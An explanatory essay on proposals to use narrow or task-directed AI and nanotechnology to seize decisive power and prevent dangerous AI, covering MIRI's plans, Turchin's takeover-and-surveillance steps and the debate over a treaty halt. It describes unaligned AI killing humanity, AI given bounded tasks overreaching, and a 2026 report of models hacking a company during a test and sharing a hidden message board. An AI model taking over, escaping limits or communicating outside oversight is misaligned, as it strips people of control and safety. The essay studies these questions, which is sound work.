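# Narrow AI, Nanotechnology and Decisive Power as a Way to Prevent Dangerous AI

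## What is being proposed, and where did the idea come from?

Some writers on AI risk have proposed using narrow AI to prevent dangerous AI. A company or government would build an AI that is very good at some branch of engineering but is not a general mind. It would use this AI to develop a technology that gives it overwhelming power, then use that power to stop everyone else from building an AI that could wipe out humanity. Advanced nanotechnology is the usual example of such a technology. Nobody has written a definitive version of the proposal. Its parts come from several authors, the earliest writing in the 1980s, and they disagree about some of the most important parts. The organisation that did most to spread the idea now campaigns for an international halt to AI development instead.

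### The vocabulary

A narrow AI is competent in only one field or a few. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a clear example. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do most of the intellectual work that people can do, and a superintelligence is far better than people at nearly all of it. The boundary between narrow and general is blurry. A system that designs molecular machines might need chemistry, physics, some understanding of how laboratories work and the ability to plan over months, and at some point that range becomes too broad to call one field.

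Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers or users intend. In this literature, dangerous AI mostly means an AGI or superintelligence that its builders have failed to align. The standard for success can be very low. In *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) would settle for an AGI that performs one major engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

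A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The researcher Kaj Sotala uses the term major strategic advantage for a lead that would let its holder cause catastrophic harm but not dominate the world. Either lead might be brief. A lasting arrangement is called a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and even a moral code that everybody enforces on everybody else.

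A pivotal act is a single action that greatly and lastingly changes the odds of surviving advanced AI. Researchers once used "pivotal" for disasters too, but since late 2021 they have mostly kept it for actions with good results. Making a billion dollars on the stock market would not count, and neither would curing cancer, because it would leave the AI problem unchanged. Destroying every chip factory on Earth is a borderline case at best, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation, and by then better algorithms might be able to run an AGI on the old chips.

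Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing in which machines build products, including more such machines, by placing molecules or atoms in chosen positions. Its central device is the assembler. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that an assembler would use physical force to supply the energy for a chemical bond, whereas ordinary chemistry relies on reactions in solution.

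### The argument as a chain

The proposal rests on five claims, and it needs all of them.

| Claim | What tests it |
|---|---|
| Someone will build dangerous AI unless someone else stops them. | Why think that only a decisive act could prevent dangerous AI? |
| Ordinary means, such as laws, treaties and voluntary restraint, will not stop them. | Why think that only a decisive act could prevent dangerous AI? |
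| A limited AI can produce a decisive technology. | Can an AI be narrow and still design decisive technology? Could molecular nanotechnology work, and how close is it? How much could AI speed up the development of nanotechnology? What other decisive advantages might narrow AI give? |
| That technology gives lasting control. | Could the winner really stop dangerous AI, and for how long? |
| Such control is better than the alternative. | Would rule by a singleton or a benevolent dictator be acceptable? Does planning a unilateral act make matters worse? |

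Some of these claims could still hold if part of the plan fails. If molecular nanotechnology turns out to be impossible, a limited AI might still give its owners decisive power by another route, such as codebreaking. The claim about lasting control leaves less room for failure. If the owners lose control after a year, they have gained a year, which helps only if somebody can use the time to make AI safe.

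The last claim is a comparison, so a critic has to show that some alternative is better, not just list the plan's faults. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, lists many faults in an early version of the plan, including that it would give a small group world-altering power and that most of the world would never have agreed to it. One commenter replied that the plan had always been presented as very bad, but better than every other plan. Dai's alternative is to pause or slow AI and use the time to improve human thinking. The dispute then comes back to whether ordinary means can deliver a pause.

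People also mean different things by "limited" AI. It can mean AI that is narrow in the strict sense, and safe because of what it cannot do. It can also mean task-directed AGI, a general intelligence that carries out bounded orders and has no open-ended goals. The safety of a task-directed AGI depends on its builders having aligned it well enough to stay within its orders. People who talk about using "a limited AI" to save the world have often meant the task-directed kind, and evidence about narrow systems does not necessarily apply to it.

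### "Burn all GPUs"

The best-known example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which companies train and run most large AI models. In this scenario, an AGI designs nanomachines and its owners release them to spread through the open air and destroy all GPUs. In a fuller version, the nanomachines also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, which suspends AGI development until somebody lifts the block.

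Yudkowsky offers this in *AGI Ruin* as a stand-in and does not advocate it. He calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power needed to stop other people from destroying the world within a few months or years. All the pivotal acts he knows of lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can respectably discuss, so he chose one he could honestly disown when somebody objected. He has also explicitly called it unrealistic, because the machines would have to work all over the Earth's surface, in an enormously complicated environment, without harming people or vital infrastructure. Aligning an AI for that job would be harder than it needs to be. He does not name the act he would prefer. Dai says that Yudkowsky had a different task in mind and kept it secret, and suspects that it has similar problems.

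Critics can attack the stand-in, which Yudkowsky has already conceded is a bad plan, but they cannot attack an act he has not described. Dai objects, for instance, that burning the GPUs would achieve little because everyone would start building new ones the next day. That is a good objection to the simple version, but a weaker one if the machines stay on guard. They would then have to guard successfully for as long as the danger lasts.

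Yudkowsky uses the example to test proposals for aligning AI, asking whether each could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks it then usually becomes clear either that the system could not do anything so large or that it would not be easy to align. He concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that would stop every rival project but that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. An AI able to shut down the GPUs with nanotechnology could also use it to kill everyone. In his standard illustration of how an unaligned AI would do so, the AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes an unwitting person to mix the products into a first tiny factory.

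Yudkowsky, who made nanotechnology the stock example, thus rejects the step that would make the plan safe. His colleagues seem to have agreed. In a comment on Dai's essay, a participant in discussions at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, recalls that people there considered melting all GPUs and also using AI for nanotechnology. When this participant suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, others said the act had to be much bigger. Talk of "weak nanotech" did not persuade them either, because they thought a pivotal act would require an aligned AGI. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but it fits what Yudkowsky published.

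### From assemblers to AI

The idea that one group might gain the upper hand through nanotechnology is older than the worry about AI. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised molecular nanotechnology with *Engines of Creation*, published in spring 1986 according to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. Drexler pictured assemblers as tiny machines that copy themselves. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* describes them as guiding chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules. A machine that can copy itself can also build weapons quickly and in great numbers. Drexler reasoned that the first leading force to get assemblers could pull far ahead of its rivals, and that much would then depend on who it was and how it used its lead.

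Bostrom supplied the concept of what such a leader might become, a "singleton". He was already defending a "singleton hypothesis" in November 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for people interested in radical future technology. He stressed that the hypothesis leaves the singleton's goals open, and that one possible goal is to let people pursue their own ends without coercion. In a later note, which a journal printed in 2006, he gives the core of the argument about lasting control. An agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to keep others from catching up, above all in the technologies that matter to its own security. Bostrom cites Drexler's book here.

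Bostrom was not recommending that anyone try this. In the same note, he lists outcomes that a singleton formed in advance might help to avoid, including one in which a single state or elite group gains superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology and uses it to harm everybody else or seize enormous resources. Later writers treated this kind of power as a possible way to prevent dangerous AI, but Bostrom's note presents it partly as a hazard. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he developed the AI part of the idea, in which a project with a large enough lead in self-improving AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and may use it to form a singleton.

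By then Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had proposed using a powerful AI to hold back dangerous AI. His AI Nanny, which he put forward in 2011 and published in a journal in 2012, would watch over the world and delay superintelligence until people understood it better. The later plans have the same purpose but rely on narrow AI. In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), Alexey Turchin objects that Goertzel's AI Nanny would itself be superintelligent, and that anyone who built it would face the same control problem it was meant to postpone.

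### MIRI's changes of plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did more than any other organisation to turn these ideas into a strategy. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. MIRI explains in its 2024 strategy update that the founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in the problem, and from 2013 it concentrated on the mathematical foundations.

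People disagree about what MIRI meant to do with a solution. Dai, who argued against the institute's plans from 2004 onward, says that around 2013 it still intended to build a "Friendly AI" that would alter the world on its own authority. Dai's essay at first described the aim as taking over the world to reduce existential risk, but Dai softened the phrase after a discussion with two readers. One commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, doubts that the institute planned to do any such thing itself, and remembers research, field-building and efforts to improve decision-makers' judgement. Another recalls that MIRI deliberately changed its goal around 2016, but is unsure of the date. This commenter says the new goal was a minimal AI for science and engineering that would stabilise the world, after which a team, probably of uploads (human minds running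 on computers), would solve the rest of the problem.

The published record is clearer from 2017. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) described its most likely route to success, in which a trustworthy project uses task-directed AGI to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks. These would be just enough to end the acute risk period, when some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building unsafe AI. The system would have only the capabilities it needed for the job, because MIRI expected each further capability to make alignment harder. This is the closest thing to an official statement of the proposal, though it relies on general rather than narrow AI.

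MIRI did not keep this as its working plan for long. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". During 2023 the institute moved its main effort to policy and public communication. In its 2024 update, MIRI said that until recently it had placed much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation" than in an international agreement. It said its view changed because it had lost some of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) held that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments together suspended frontier AI research. In its current description of itself, MIRI calls for stopping AI development altogether until someone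 has solved alignment.

MIRI gave up only part of this reasoning. It still thinks that someone will build dangerous AI unless someone else stops them, and in its 2024 update it still refers to a "megaproject" to end the acute risk period. One commenter under Dai's essay calls the international ban MIRI's new pivotal act. But MIRI lost confidence that anyone could align the AI that the older plan required. It also wrote in the update that policy efforts seem very unlikely to save humanity, and that all the other plans it knows of seem even less likely to.

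### Turchin's four steps

Turchin, a writer on global catastrophic risks, came closest to setting out the proposal with a strictly narrow AI. He assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe. But no authority exists that could stop every laboratory from building AGI, and he thinks only a powerful AI could guard against other dangers such as engineered pandemics. He describes this as a contradiction in which AGI must both exist and not exist. One way out is to build an AI without agency that only extends human minds, and another is to start from an uploaded human. He pursues a third, which is to build an AI without generality and use data and resources to make up for its limited intelligence. He expects such a system to come from the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the United States or China.

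The plan then has four steps:

1. Gain a decisive advantage, and know that you have it.
2. Use the advantage to take over the world.
3. Set up global surveillance, which he calls AI Police, over every source of global risk, including biological threats, nuclear weapons and unauthorised AI research.
4. Ban advanced AI research altogether, or let it advance slowly along some safe path.

The opening step requires knowing that one is ahead, because a state with a large lead may not dare to act if its rivals keep their strength vague. Turchin's example is the late 1940s, when the United States had nuclear superiority but the Soviet Union hinted in 1947 that the bomb was no longer a secret. He thinks an advantage in intelligence-gathering avoids this problem because it reveals what the other side has. The Allied codebreakers of the Second World War could infer that they were ahead, since the Axis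 powers would have switched to harder codes if they had built comparable machines.

Turchin writes that the plan "is not what we recommend". He presents it as the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, but says that carrying it out could be dangerous and immoral. It would mean starting a war against the whole world without the unlimited advantage that only a superintelligence could guarantee. He would much rather see countries form a committee for the prevention of global risks through the United Nations. He thinks this is unlikely unless a visible but modest threat, such as an approaching asteroid or a dangerous pandemic, pushes them into it. He adds that even the committee would need AI Police to watch for dangerous research.

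The disclaimer is in tension with the rest of the paper. Turchin calls the solution "dangerous but realistic" in his summary, and he suggests in the closing lines that, whatever the risks, an approach based on narrow AI could be humanity's only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence. He doesn't endorse the plan, but he treats it as more than a thought experiment.

His own estimates also weaken the plan. He concedes that most of the advantages he describes are major rather than decisive in Sotala's sense, and that the smaller the advantage, the riskier and more violent its use could be. He adds that any decisive advantage might last no more than a year, so whoever held it would have to complete the takeover and set up the surveillance system within that time. He also assumed that narrow AI would advance while AGI lagged behind, which was a reasonable description of 2018. General-purpose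 language models have since moved to the front of the field, so anyone following the plan today would have less time between building a useful narrow system and the arrival of the general one it is supposed to prevent.

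## Why think that only a decisive act could prevent dangerous AI?

Turchin's plan and MIRI's older one call for different kinds of AI, but both start from the problem that a laboratory can make its own AI safe without making anyone else's safe. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish local solutions, which align or confine one particular AI, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. They found far fewer global proposals than local ones. Daniel Dewey, a researcher on AI risk, had suggested four types of global solution: international coordination, a superintelligent AI acting worldwide on its own authority, a human project empowered by AI, and some other decisive technological advantage. All except international coordination leave one actor with overwhelming power, so the case for a decisive act rests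 largely on ruling out international coordination.

Written out as four premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

1. More and more groups will become able to build dangerous AI.
2. At least one of them will build it unless something stops them.
3. Laws, treaties and voluntary restraint will not stop them in time.
4. Nothing else that people can do without powerful AI will stop them either.
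5. Therefore, whoever first has a powerful enough AI must use it to stop everyone else.

The conclusion also needs an assumption that its defenders seldom state, which is that many partial measures cannot add up to enough.

### Working backwards from a good future

MIRI's 2017 fundraising appeal gives the longest version of this reasoning. MIRI started from a good long-run future for all sentient beings and worked backwards, asking how each step would most likely come about, until it reached something people could do today. MIRI thought that nobody could yet say much with confidence about what such a future should contain, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. So humanity would first need a stable period in which to improve its judgement and work out how to align fully autonomous AIs.

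The acute risk period has to end before a stable period can begin. MIRI expected this to require a "risk-mitigating technology" and thought there were several plausible candidates, though it named none. It also expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period, so it thought the most likely source of a risk-mitigating technology was a task-directed AGI with the bare minimum of capability.

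The remaining links concern the people doing the work. They would need tight security, trustworthy leadership, and a large enough lead over their rivals to spend substantial time on safety. They would also need to understand what all of their system's AGI-grade computation was doing. MIRI believed that no existing project met all of these conditions. It promised to say more about them, but a reader who later asked about the missing explanation was told that parts of the subject were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing.

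Some readers misread "minimal aligned AGI" to mean that developers could do the minimum of alignment work and then go ahead. MIRI answered that developers should work as hard as possible on safety and also minimize the system's capabilities. A good design should still fail safely if the system turned out to be much smarter than anyone intended. Other readers mistook the list for MIRI's own plan, but it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well.

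As that clarification shows, MIRI assumed a good outcome and asked for the most probable route to it. A person could therefore accept every link in the chain and still think that the whole sequence will almost certainly not happen. MIRI thought other routes were less likely but still worth some of the world's resources. The chain excludes international agreement when it moves from ending the acute risk period to using a technology to end it, and the appeal contains no argument for that step. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said only that the difficulties of enacting and enforcing such an agreement were obvious.

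### Yudkowsky's time limit

*AGI Ruin* argues more fully for leaving out international agreement. Yudkowsky points out that GPUs are everywhere and researchers constantly improve and publish their algorithms. He supposes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and that weaker and weaker actors will then become able to do it with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth.

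Yudkowsky had described the same window in a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In the best case, according to the transcript, there would be three months to two years in which very few actors had AGI and could choose not to scale it up to a lethal level. Somebody would have to use that time to prevent the world's destruction.

Yudkowsky doesn't derive these figures, but the general pattern is plausible. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as also developing frontier models. That is already eight organisations in two countries. If one of them reaches AGI, others will probably follow soon.

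Yudkowsky defends the fourth premise with a dilemma. If people can already carry out an act that would stop every rival, they should do it now and not wait for AI, but he sees no such act. If the act does need AI, then the AI must be able to do something its makers could not work out for themselves, against opponents about as capable as those makers. Such an AI would be too capable for weakness to make it safe. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe too, but building one will not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

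The first half of this dilemma is too hasty, because some acts are physically possible today but politically impossible, and the politics can change. A worldwide halt to AI development would need inspectors, lists of chips and a willingness to punish cheats, none of which requires superintelligence. Governments would not have agreed to a halt in 2021, but they might after a serious accident. MIRI's own turn to policy depended on this difference between physical and political impossibility.

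Yudkowsky claims that restraint by the leading companies falls far short of what is needed, but he makes an exception for a complete halt. His position is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that a treaty could never work.

### Turchin's contradiction

Turchin reaches a similar conclusion from engineering safety. Nobody wants a nuclear reactor with an unpredictable chain reaction, he writes, and even in a bomb the reaction should be predictable. If engineers cannot prove that a self-improving AI is safe, or test it in small steps, they should not build it. But a developer who follows this rule cannot make anyone else follow it. This leads Turchin to the contradiction that AGI must both exist and not exist. He takes this way of framing the problem from TRIZ, a method of inventive problem-solving in which one states a problem as a contradiction and looks for a way to remove it.

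Turchin also claims that only a powerful AI could guard against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so that even a perfectly enforced ban on AGI would leave people in danger. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on this claim, which is the weaker part of Turchin's case. Governments could ban general systems and still use narrow ones against pandemics, and Turchin does not show that other public health measures would fail.

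Turchin also quickly rejects cooperation as improbable because the United States and China are in an AI arms race, citing two works from 2017 and 2018. An arms race gives both sides a strong reason to cheat on an agreement, but they could still make one. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated several arms control treaties during their own arms race.

### Would institutions fail?

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who also criticised the harm done by planning a unilateral act, argued that an AI company would not have to do everything itself. Well before it had AGI, it could demonstrate surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to bring in regulation. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied with the best-known evidence against relying on such demonstrations, which is gain-of-function research, where scientists make pathogens more transmissible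 or more dangerous. Governments had plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations, but they still had not banned it. Wentworth asked by what mechanism a demonstration of AI would do better.

He thought the two cases were not very alike, and that the differences made things worse for AI. People know what a plague looks like and why it is frightening, whereas the worst problems in AI are hard to notice. There is also no giant economic incentive to do gain-of-function research, as there is for AI. Yudkowsky made the same point by challenging Critch to get gain-of-function research banned, since that should be vastly simpler.

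About a year later, Wentworth partly took the comment back. He wrote that he should probably lose some "Bayes points", an informal measure of credit for good predictions. There was still no ban on AI capabilities research, and he did not expect one, but the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping such work.

The comparison shows that ideas and demonstrations are not always enough. But it is one case, and Wentworth makes it sound a little bleaker than it was. The United States paused federal funding for some of this research from 2014 to 2017 and again in 2025, although a funding pause is much weaker than a ban. One participant in the discussion also suggested that a dangerous virus threatens individuals more than governments, whereas an AI that could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself, and states tend to protect themselves.

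Wentworth went further in the same exchange, saying that aiming for a unilateral pivotal act rather than a multilateral one would raise the chance of carrying one out by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how other people would react. He gave no calculation to support this increase of at least a hundredfold. But he was right that Critch had listed the drawbacks of one approach without comparing the two approaches' chances of success.

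Speed may be a better reason for pessimism than the record on biology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years AI models have gone from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading developers. Legislatures might therefore act too late, even if they would eventually do the right thing.

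### Can smaller measures add up?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky within weeks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AIs could lower the danger in several ways at once, none of which has to be decisive by itself. They could speed up alignment research and demonstrate convincingly what unaligned AI might do. They could also use up "free energy", meaning the easy opportunities that nobody has yet taken and that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

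Christiano agrees that a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of geopolitical coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of meeting a challenge of this sort, and the response to COVID made him less confident that it would.

Limiting access to powerful computers by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano thinks it much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. A lab that gained enough hard power to impose the same limit could also dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He argues that preferring that route would require extreme confidence about the details of policy, and he doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to have it. I find no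 good answer to this in Yudkowsky's list, where he dismisses milder measures mainly on the ground that they would not stop the next lab.

Much of the disagreement depends on how suddenly powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky imagines a system that quickly becomes able to build nanotechnology and kill everyone, in a world much like today's. Christiano expects that earlier systems will already have transformed research by then, or killed people by more ordinary means. Small improvements in the defenders' position help if progress is gradual, because the defenders will have AIs nearly as good as the attacker's, but they may not help at all if one system jumps far ahead of the rest.

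Ngo had raised one of these smaller measures in 2021, when he suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He added that anyone able to align such a system should first use a less demanding one for some other pivotal act. Christiano answers that people do not have to trust the AI's research blindly, because in almost every field checking work is much easier than producing it.

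Drexler, who had first described what a leading force might do with assemblers, proposed an alternative: using AIs with focused abilities in engineering design, strategic planning and adversarial testing to build the physical basis of a "defensively stable world". One team of AIs would plan attacks, another would plan defences, and people would keep strengthening the defences in response. The defenders would move first, so they could assemble very large physical resources in advance and restrict what potential adversaries could get. Yudkowsky had asked what weak systems could do to flip the table before stronger ones destroyed the world. Drexler answered that he planned to bolt the table to the floor, after which strong systems could plan whatever they liked with limited effect.

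This proposal aims to make dangerous AI survivable, which none of the four premises rules out. It does not require anyone to prevent such AI from existing. Yudkowsky preferred a single AGI that thinks only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. He argued that AIs set to watch one another would have to think about deception and other AIs, which he wanted to keep them from thinking about. Another participant doubted that careful researchers could find adequate focused systems before less careful researchers built a more integrated one.

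Drexler's plan also has a political difficulty, because somebody must decide who counts as a potential adversary and keep resources from them. The plan resembles a treaty with better engineering if governments do this together, but if one government does it alone, the plan starts to resemble the decisive advantage it was supposed to replace.

### What a halt would involve

MIRI has since described what it thinks an adequate agreement would contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join later. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft's limits are based on training compute and the number of chips in one place, with chips measured in units of the Nvidia H100, an AI processor.

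| Limit | What would happen above it |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s or their equivalent, costing about $500,000 in 2025 | The owner must move the chips to a monitored facility |
| 10²² operations in a training run | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| 10²³ operations of post-training, meaning further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| 10²⁴ operations in any training run | Prohibited |

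These limits are strict. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, beginning with GPT-4, and the ceiling is less than a tenth of what any of those models took. The limits also reinforce each other. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a group that hid a cluster of that size could make little progress with present methods.

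If somebody found a way to train the same model with a hundredth of the computation, the five years would shrink to 18 days. This is the time limit Yudkowsky describes, and it is why the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. The draft expressly allows narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, which weakens Turchin's claim that a ban on AGI would leave people defenceless against other dangers.

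Verification would start with the supply chain, which has few suppliers at several stages. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and only ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses. A new technical body would track the chips from the factory onwards, and inspectors would check what the chips were doing in the monitored facilities. Inspectors could, for example, limit the speed of connections between chips to prevent the kinds of work required for prohibited training. A facility that could not show what its chips were doing would have to close. Members could demand inspections at short notice, whistleblowers would have confidential channels, and the United States and China would also use their own intelligence agencies.

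MIRI takes most of these measures from existing practice in nuclear and chemical arms control. That practice is evidence that states sometimes accept intrusive inspection. It is weaker evidence that they would accept it here, because research is harder to see than missiles and the economic cost would be much greater. The two leading members would also have to act by unanimous consent, so either could block a decision. Keeping the limits effective for decades is another problem.

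If sanctions and other measures fail, the draft still allows members to carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. The council of leading members would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. So the choice between a treaty and a decisive act is partly about who may authorise coercion, and under what rules. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage already restrains states without any treaty.

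MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It imagines them starting with shared commitments, such as not using AI to attack critical infrastructure, then exchanging information and jointly testing verification. A crisis or near miss might speed up the process. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI also described a fallback for governments that are not ready to halt. They could build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later.

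### What governments did in 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could quickly remove an advanced model from the market. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for frontier models and expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes how a secret letter, sent without warning, in effect withdrew a technology worldwide.

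Other companies noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. It could not release the model broadly until officials approved that in July. Adam Conner (2026), writing for the Center for American Progress in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, treats the result as de facto licensing and argues that the president took this control without explicit authority from Congress.

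This episode supports Critch's view more than Wentworth's. Within about two months of a company demonstrating an alarming capability, the government had intervened, even though its own order had just disclaimed that kind of intervention. This counts against the claim that governments cannot act at the speed of AI.

But the government's directive concerned who could use two existing models, and did not try to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites news reports that officials feared adversaries could jailbreak the models, getting around their safety controls. Anthropic objected that one narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. This dispute was about misuse, and a laboratory could fully satisfy the government and still train an AI that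 nobody could control.

The policy also lasted only 18 days, until the department lifted its restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. By October the government still had not published its framework, and Conner could not establish which models it covered. Lifting the restrictions left open whether a licensing regime should exist at all, and in what circumstances, a question that an essay in Lawfare had raised while they were in force. A state that can stop a model but has no settled rule for doing so gives other states little reason to trust it as a partner in a halt.

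### Voluntary delays and a proposed ban

Companies have also begun to slow themselves down. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause or slow frontier development. Anthropic said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. According to an account from Fudan University, it reasoned that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims. Yudkowsky, who wants limits on Anthropic, makes the same point about restraint.

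Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how alarm grew over the summer after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The investigation found that models in training had for months been able to use what amounted to a shared message board. Some companies temporarily changed pace, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that ad hoc decisions were not enough and that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing.

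On 30 November Amodei announced a larger step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research would continue. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. This estimate comes from a model of the future and could easily be far off, but the true figure would have to be many times larger for a delay like this to provide a stable period.

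A law could bind every company in a country at once. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the act would cover systems already in use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

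Even the full Act would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Its supporters could reply that a national law is a sensible place to begin, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar case. The group's long-term plan puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks the reverse order may be better in practice. This would defeat the argument for a decisive act only if the domestic law led to an agreement with China before developers in either country built dangerous AI.

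## Can an AI be narrow and still design decisive technology?

If governments do not arrange a halt in time, the plan needs an AI that can design something decisive without becoming the danger itself. Existing narrow systems are far from this. AlphaFold 2 does not choose which protein would be useful, plan the experiments or work out why one failed. Yudkowsky thinks any system able to do all of that would be too capable to be kept safe by weakness. Several people, including Yudkowsky, have nevertheless sketched AIs that would be very good at engineering and capable of as little else as possible. Some of these designs restrict the orders the AI carries out, and others restrict what it knows or thinks about.

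### An AGI that takes orders

MIRI's 2017 plan relied on task-directed AGI. According to *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, such a system must be able to complete each order with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Bostrom calls this kind of system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own authority.

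Giving an AGI a task with a definite end is hard. If someone tells it to paint a car pink, it should paint the car and stop. But if it tries to be as certain as possible that the car is pink, it can always do more, such as adding another coat, guarding the car or building better cameras to check the colour. Arbital lists this as an open problem, along with limiting side effects and checking that a plan is safe before the AGI carries it out.

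A task-directed AGI should still be easier to build safely than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a job. Its builders can try to limit its abilities to those the job requires. They also need to describe only one safe job, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, rather than everything people value. Arbital estimates that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", while leaving the users with a continuing temptation to misuse their power.

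Paul Christiano disputed part of this in comments on the entry. He doubted that an AI could carry out instructions well without also being good at predicting the people who gave them, and he argued that an AI that can predict them hardly needs to keep asking. An order-following AI that is safe when it consults people could be modified to consult them only occasionally and otherwise act on its prediction of their answer. Christiano claimed that this modified AI would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original would have failed too. A defender of the order-following design replied that predicting people fully and correctly is a much harder problem. An AI could make a burrito, avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large effects it expected without forecasting what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society.

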